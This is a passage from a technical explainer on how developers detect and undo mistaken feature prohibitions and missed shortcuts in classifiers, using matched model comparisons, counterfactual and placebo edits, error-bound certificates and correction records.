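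The experiments are better evidence. They use two datasets, one with 200 bird species and one with 50 kinds of animal. In the noisy versions, the researchers altered the labels in each group of related concepts, such as wing colours, with 40% probability. Concept AUC measures how well the model recognises the concepts themselves.

| Dataset and noise | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method | Concept AUC, ordinary training | Concept AUC, new method |
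|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, none added | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Birds, 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Animals, none added | 90.0% | 91.5% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Animals, 40% | 87.8% | 87.7% | 0.74 | 0.89 |

On the birds, the method was 9.8 points more accurate with noise and 4.7 points more accurate without it, so only about half of its advantage under noise is clearly due to handling the added errors. On the animals, it did not improve accuracy under noise, but ordinary training had lost only about 2 points to the noise.

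The noisy bird model identified 78% of the birds correctly but recognised the concepts rather poorly, with a concept AUC of 0.70. This suggests that its concept scores contained information their names don't describe. An overseer who forbade such a model to use "red wing" might be forbidding it to use something else.

Concept preference optimisation does not directly address either of the two errors about permissions. It can help indirectly with relevant features, because noise in a concept's recorded values weakens the concept's influence, much as a partial prohibition would. But if someone has approved a shortcut as a concept, better training on its values could make the model use the shortcut more.

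### Relearning a feature in each setting

Some features help predict the label in every setting, but their relationship to the label changes between settings. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping these unstable features and relearning how to use them in each new setting. The method finds the stable features by comparing several training environments. In a new setting, it uses predictions from the stable features as provisional labels to relearn how the unstable features relate to the label, so it needs no correct labels from that setting.

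Suppose feature A matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. Feature B matched it 85% of the time in training but matches only 10% of the time in a new hospital. If the two features err independently, they will agree on 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 30% of the new cases. The developer can observe that agreement rate and use it to calculate B's match rate, which is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 10%. The model can then predict the opposite of what B indicates and be right 90% of the time. It would be right 75% of the time if B were forbidden, and 10% of the time if it used B as it did in training.

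This greatly reduces the harm from wrongly marking a relevant feature as a shortcut. If B still matches the label 85% of the time in the new hospital, the model relearns that figure and loses little, provided it has enough new cases. L in the decision rule becomes small, so the developer can mark features as unstable on weaker evidence.

A missed shortcut is still dangerous. Suppose someone wrongly treats B as the stable feature and A as the unstable one. In the new hospital, the model relearns A from B's mostly wrong predictions and estimates that A matches the label (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 21% of the time. It continues to follow B and is right in only 10% of cases. The calculation also fails if the two features tend to be wrong in the same cases, because how often they agree then no longer shows how accurate either one is.

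### Treating an instruction as evidence of intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the problem that designers write instructions with particular situations in mind. In its example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer doesn't think of lava, which is absent from the training environment, so the reward function assigns it no penalty. A robot that followed the reward function literally in a new environment might drive straight through lava.

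The method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The probability of writing a particular reward is proportional to e^(βV), where V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in that environment by the designer's true standard, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses well. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava. The robot then plans cautiously across the possible values and avoids lava.

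The same reasoning gives different results for a feature that an overseer approved and one that the overseer never had a chance to judge. Suppose half the features in a new kind of input are shortcuts, and an overseer marks 80% of the shortcuts they see and 5% of the relevant features. A feature that the overseer saw and left unmarked then has a 17% probability of being a shortcut (odds of 0.20 to 0.95). If the feature never appeared in the examples the overseer reviewed, the probability stays at 50%. With a threshold of 29%, the developer would keep the first feature and forbid the second until someone had judged it.

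This approach mainly addresses missed shortcuts. It can also help keep a prohibition from being applied outside the context where it was right. For example, if an overseer reviewing short factual answers said to ignore length, that instruction is weak evidence about whether length matters in explanations.

The method still requires someone to list the features that might matter and to assume how competent the overseer was. It can also cause the opposite error, because a model that avoids every unfamiliar feature will avoid some relevant ones. How often this happens depends on the assumed share of shortcuts. If only one unfamiliar feature in eight were a shortcut, the unseen feature would have a 12.5% probability of being one, and the developer would keep it under the same threshold.

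## Checking a revised model and withdrawing a correction

Cautious training limits the damage from a wrong verdict, but a developer can detect the error only by testing the model on inputs where the features no longer go together as they did in training. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *Stable but Wrong* why an ordinary validation score isn't enough. They selected chest X-rays so that every training and validation image of an enlarged heart was a front-to-back view and every normal image was a back-to-front view. A network trained on these images scored 97.9% in validation but 39.6% on 53 test images with the opposite pairing.

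### Comparing matched models

To check a correction, the developer first trains a second model without it and keeps everything else the same, including the data, the starting weights and the number of training steps. The developer then compares the two models separately for each group, using data from changed conditions, such as another hospital. Training a third model with a deliberately meaningless correction can also help, because methods such as CDEP can raise accuracy regardless of what the mask marks.

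The figures in the next table are invented. In both cases an overseer has forbidden one feature, and the developer has grouped the new inputs by whether that feature and one other feature point to the wrong answer.

| Inputs in the new data | Case A, no correction | Case A, corrected | Case B, no correction | Case B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature misleads | 94% | 81% | 97% | 95% |
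| Only the forbidden feature misleads | Too few to measure | Too few to measure | 70% | 91% |
| Only the other feature misleads | 88% | 68% | 88% | 66% |
| Both mislead | Too few to measure | Too few to measure | 30% | 56% |

Case A suggests that the overseer wrongly forbade a feature. The feature still points to the right answer almost everywhere, and the model does worse without it even when nothing misleads the model. Case B suggests that the overseer missed a shortcut. The overseer was right to forbid the first feature, which often misleads, but the corrected model now follows the other one. Withdrawing the correction would regain 22 points in the third row but lose 21 and 26 points in the second and fourth rows. It would be better to correct the other feature as well.

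A drop in the top row doesn't prove that the overseer was wrong, because removing a real shortcut can also lower accuracy. The evidence of a mistake is stronger if the forbidden feature still matches the right answer in the new data and conditions there have really changed.

Alavi's results on the original Waterbirds photographs are an example of a successful correction. After training on random backgrounds, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 94.4% for waterbirds on land and from 86.0% to 98.9% for landbirds on water. It fell by less than 2 points in the other two groups. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, barely changed (98.0% and 97.9%), so an overseer who checked only that average would have seen almost no sign of the correction.

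UrbanCars provides a real example of a missed shortcut. Alavi compared ordinary training with Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to images an early version of the model gets wrong. With Just Train Twice, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 75.7% on images where both the background and the second object misled the network, but fell from 88.4% to 75.8% where only the second object did.

Leaving out a relevant feature can also reduce accuracy in just one group. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) sorted drawings of robots into two types, using models that first predict named concepts such as the shape of the feet. One list of concepts included whether the feet were pointed or flat. Another described feet only by the six styles in the training data, so it could not describe the feet of the 40% of test robots with new styles. When every listed concept was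 set to its true value, accuracy on robots with new foot styles was 91% with the first list and 77% with the second. On the other robots, it was 93% and 92%. Nobody had forbidden the use of foot shape, but the second list still left the model without that information for the new styles.

The comparison should also reproduce how people will use the model. In another test, Skirzyński and colleagues did not allow the model to give "has knees" a negative weight. The true weight was negative, so training set the model's weight to zero, which in effect forbade a relevant feature. A practitioner might well choose the same rule, because both types of robot can have knees and the model detected knees no better than chance.

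The restriction lowered training accuracy only from 93.0% to 91.5%. On test images, the restricted model was more accurate than the original because it no longer relied on a badly detected concept. When the researchers supplied the true value of every concept, as an expert might, the original model gained about 8 points and the restricted one only 1 or 2, which made the original more accurate. A developer who tested both models without an expert's help would therefore have kept the mistaken restriction.

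When the correction applies to a reward model, the developer has to train a separate language model on each version of the reward and compare the models' answers.

Small groups make all these comparisons imprecise. Zhang and colleagues' network was right on 10 of the 25 back-to-front X-rays of enlarged hearts, which gives a 95% interval of 21% to 61%. It helps to test both models on the same inputs and count those that only one model gets right. Suppose that, out of 500 inputs, the uncorrected model alone is right on 40 and the corrected model alone on 15. If the correction made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand comparisons. Training several pairs of models shows whether the difference depends on the random start.

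### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing accuracy shows where the revised model does better or worse, but not which features it uses. To find out, the developer can change one feature in many inputs and measure how the model's output changes.

Counting how often the prediction flips when one feature is reversed can miss shortcuts that support the same answer. Suppose a relevant feature adds 1.0 to a model's score for the right answer and two shortcuts add 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing either shortcut lowers the score to 1.0, which is still positive, so the prediction stays the same. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, and the model gets the answer wrong. Measuring the change in score would reveal each shortcut separately, because reversing either one lowers the score by 1.6.

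This is why the flip test found nothing in three of the five runs of Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts. Retraining on whatever the flip test found gave an average worst-group accuracy of 14.1% across the five runs, compared with 71.2% for the score test.

The next table shows score changes from one run on the watermarked bird photographs. Each figure is the average absolute change in the gap between the network's scores for the two classes.

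| Edit | Uncorrected network | Background covered | Background and watermark covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in a bird of the other class | 9.39 | 12.51 | 14.03 |
| Randomise the background | 3.04 | Not retested | Not retested |
| Randomise the watermark | 1.54 | 1.68 | Not retested |
| Most disruptive harmless edit (mirroring or cropping) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The bird swap had the largest effect, so a large effect shows only that the network uses a feature, not that the feature is a shortcut. Comparing effects before and after a correction is more informative. If the overseer was right, the forbidden feature's effect should fall to about that of the harmless edits. A drop in the effect of a feature that everyone considers relevant suggests that the correction has suppressed that feature too. A rise in another feature's effect may point to a missed shortcut. For example, the watermark's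 effect rose in all five runs after Alavi covered the background.

The scale of the scores varies between networks, so comparing each change with the harmless edits on the same network is safer. By that measure, the effect of the bird swap rose from 11 to 15 times that of the harmless edits.

This check can reveal damage that group accuracy does not show. Alavi also trained a network on a random mix of edits, about 1.7% of which replaced the bird without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 76.3%, but the network came to rely less on the bird. When Alavi swapped the birds in test images, the share that the network classified by the new bird fell from 58.8% to 45.8%.

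### Placebo edits

The developer should compare each edit with a placebo, which is a harmless edit of the same kind, such as replacing one forest with another.

Alavi first compared real edits with slight changes in brightness and blur, which were much too mild to serve as a baseline. By this standard, 10 of 30 placebo edits counted as evidence that the network relied on the feature, as did 9 of 28 edits to shortcuts that the network had already learned to ignore. A developer would have wrongly concluded that those nine corrections had failed.

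When Alavi required each edit to have a larger effect than a matching placebo, neither kind of false alarm occurred, and all 34 real edits from the first round of testing still passed. On the original Waterbirds photographs, for example, changing the type of background lowered the score by about 9 points on the images that the network classified most confidently, while a placebo lowered it by about 2. Alavi chose the stricter comparison after seeing the first results, so its success is weaker evidence than it would be if the test had been planned in advance.

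Placebos can also show that a drop in accuracy was not caused by an overseer entering wrong values. Skirzyński and colleagues tested models that used lists of concepts a program had chosen or labelled. Some became less accurate when the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers gave each model its own predictions back, rounded to yes or no. The models had been relying on extra information in the exact probabilities, such as the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, and any replacement removed it.

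### A bound that includes the checker's mistakes

Alavi combines these measurements into a certificate, which is an upper limit on the revised model's error rate under the kinds of change that the edits represent. It requires three random samples:

- ordinary labelled inputs, to measure the model's error rate
- edited inputs that the automatic check has accepted, to measure how often an edit changes the prediction
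- a smaller set of accepted edits that an auditor inspects, to estimate how many changed the correct answer

The developer must not have used any of these samples to train the model or choose the edits. For each type of edit, the limit is

e + s₁ + (c + s₂) / (1 − d)

Here e is the error rate on ordinary inputs and c is the share of accepted edits that change the prediction. The terms s₁ and s₂ allow for chance variation in the samples, and d is the audit's upper bound on the share of bad edits. The highest limit among the edit types also applies to any mixture of them.

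The formula adds e and c because a model that is wrong on an edited input either was already wrong on the original or changed its prediction after the edit. Dividing by 1 − d allows for bad edits that may leave predictions unchanged and so lower the measured rate of change. For example, if 10% of the accepted edits are bad and none of those changes a prediction, a 9% rate of change across all accepted edits means a 10% rate among the good ones.

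The audit is necessary because automatic checks can fail badly. When Alavi used an image generator to edit photographs of birds and cars, the generator altered the main object in 75% to 81% of cases. A vision-language model then checked the edits, and 39% to 81% of those it accepted had altered the object, depending on the dataset. Protecting the object from the generator reduced this to zero in the same test.

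For the bird photographs with watermarks, Alavi used 2,897 test birds, audited 50 edits of each type and found no bad ones. The bound on the share of bad edits, d, was 9.1% rather than 5.8% because the overall risk of error was split among several estimates. The chance terms were 2.7 points for the error rate on ordinary inputs and 2.9 points for the rate at which edits changed the prediction. If those rates were 1.5% and 1%, the limit would be 1.5 + 2.7 + (1.0 + 2.9) / 0.909, or about 8.5%.

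| Revised model | Certified limit | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, whole network retrained | 7.8% to 8.9% | 1.6% to 1.8% |
| Birds, only the last layer retrained | 10.2% to 12.3% | 2.3% to 3.3% |
| Cats and dogs, whole network retrained | 40.3% on average | 26.8% on average |

The limit held in every case but was loose. In the bird case, most of the slack comes from the chance terms and the audit, so larger samples would reduce it. In the cat and dog case, the limit is high mainly because the network was wrong on about 28% of ordinary images.

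A high limit can show that a correction didn't work or that the edits are unreliable. It can't identify a wrongly forbidden feature, because forbidding one would raise the ordinary error rate just as a hard task would. A low limit doesn't show that the overseer's labels were right either, because the formula leaves out shortcuts outside the tested edits. For instance, the network that had learned to ignore four of eight shortcuts scored 100.0% where only those four misled it, and a certificate based on them would not have covered its failures on the other four.

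The certificate also doesn't cover combinations of edits. In one simulation, reversing two shortcuts separately changed 24.0% and 19.5% of predictions, but reversing both made the model wrong every time. The certificate can also fail if the automatic check tends to reject the edits that the model handles badly. When Alavi simulated a check that rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed a prediction, the certificate's limit was too low in 98% of trials. When the check rejected 50% of them, the limit held in every trial.

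An edit that leaves the shortcut in place causes a less obvious problem. It will rarely change the prediction, so it can make a model look robust when it isn't. In the tests on birds and cars, only 14% to 43% of the accepted generated edits changed the type of background, although some were not meant to change it.

### Lifting a correction

If these checks suggest the overseer was wrong, the developer can withdraw some corrections immediately. The developer can switch an internal feature back on, as long as nobody has retrained the rest of the network to work without it. A length penalty subtracted from a reward is just as easy to remove, but a language model already trained on that reward will keep the behavior it learned.

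Other corrections change the model's weights. The simplest remedy is to restore a model saved before the correction, then reapply any later corrections that were sound. This is easier if the developer made the correction by retraining only the last layer, because they can keep both versions of that layer and swap them.

Retraining just the last layer works only if the rest of the network still represents the features that layer needs. With a network already trained on ImageNet, Alavi reached 95.7% worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs by retraining the last layer, compared with 98.2% by retraining the whole network. On the cats and dogs, the network had learned from scratch with the shortcuts present and had never learned to represent the animals well. Retraining its last layer reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for the whole network. Similarly, a new last layer may not restore a relevant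 feature if the correction removed it from the layers below.

Without a saved model, the developer can try to remove the mistake with further training. Zhang and colleagues tested this on small photographs in ten categories. They taught a network a shortcut by adding a faint square patch to the corner of every car image, then measured how often adding the patch to other images changed the prediction. This sensitivity was 0.335, compared with 0.012 for the same network before it learned the shortcut.

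They then continued training with a few counterexamples. Half were images of other things with the patch added and the correct label kept, and half were images of cars without the patch. A control run used the same images without any patches. Both runs included a large sample of ordinary images to preserve what the network had already learned.

| Number of added images | Sensitivity with counterexamples | Sensitivity with the control images |
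|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 |

With 50 added images, accuracy on cars also rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. But the network was still about eight times as sensitive to the patch as it had been before learning the shortcut, so the counterexamples had not fully undone the mistake. More than a third of the improvement also appeared in the control, which is another reason to use matched comparisons. Networks that had never learned the shortcut lost at most 1 point of overall accuracy from the same training.

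New evidence has to bear directly on a model's mistaken judgment to change it. In 19 runs of a simulated search for the best of many possible experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that a model had settled on a good region and overlooked a better one. Ten extra observations from random places changed its ranking in none of the runs, while five from the overlooked region changed it in all 19.

In both experiments, the researchers already knew what the mistake was, and they tested only how to remove a false belief or a shortcut. Restoring a wrongly forbidden feature would require examples in which that feature changes along with the correct answer, and the results for the patch don't show how many would be enough.

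### What to record

Withdrawing a correction is much easier if the developer can find out why someone made it. The example below is an invented record for a model that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature and verdict | Skin outside the lesion: ignore |
| Who judged it | Two dermatologists, working separately |
| Intended use | Telling melanomas from moles in magnified images at one clinic |
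| Evidence | Both saw the same heatmaps and judged 18 of 20 planted features correctly; no data from other clinics |
| Method and saved version | Penalty on explanations; copy of the model from before the correction |
| Other corrections in force | Ignore rulers and pen marks |
| What would reverse the verdict | On 500 images from a second clinic, the corrected model makes at least 25 more errors than its matched model, and the losses include images where no known shortcut misleads |
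| When to review it | Before adding any other diagnosis |

The overseers' names matter because one overseer's mistake may affect several verdicts, and someone can use the name to find those verdicts and review them together. What the overseers saw matters for the same reason, since these two relied on the same heatmaps. The intended use helps a reviewer tell when a sound verdict no longer applies, as would happen here if the clinic extended the model to actinic keratosis, where the surrounding skin is relevant.

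The list of other corrections helps people interpret later tests. In case B of the invented table, lifting a correct prohibition improves one group's accuracy only because the model still uses another shortcut. Someone who didn't know which shortcuts remained uncorrected could mistake that improvement for proof that the prohibition was wrong.

Before running the test, the developer should write down which result would reverse the verdict. Alavi's tolerances for bad edits to the bird photographs were too high, but Alavi had registered them in advance, so it was clear that they had failed.
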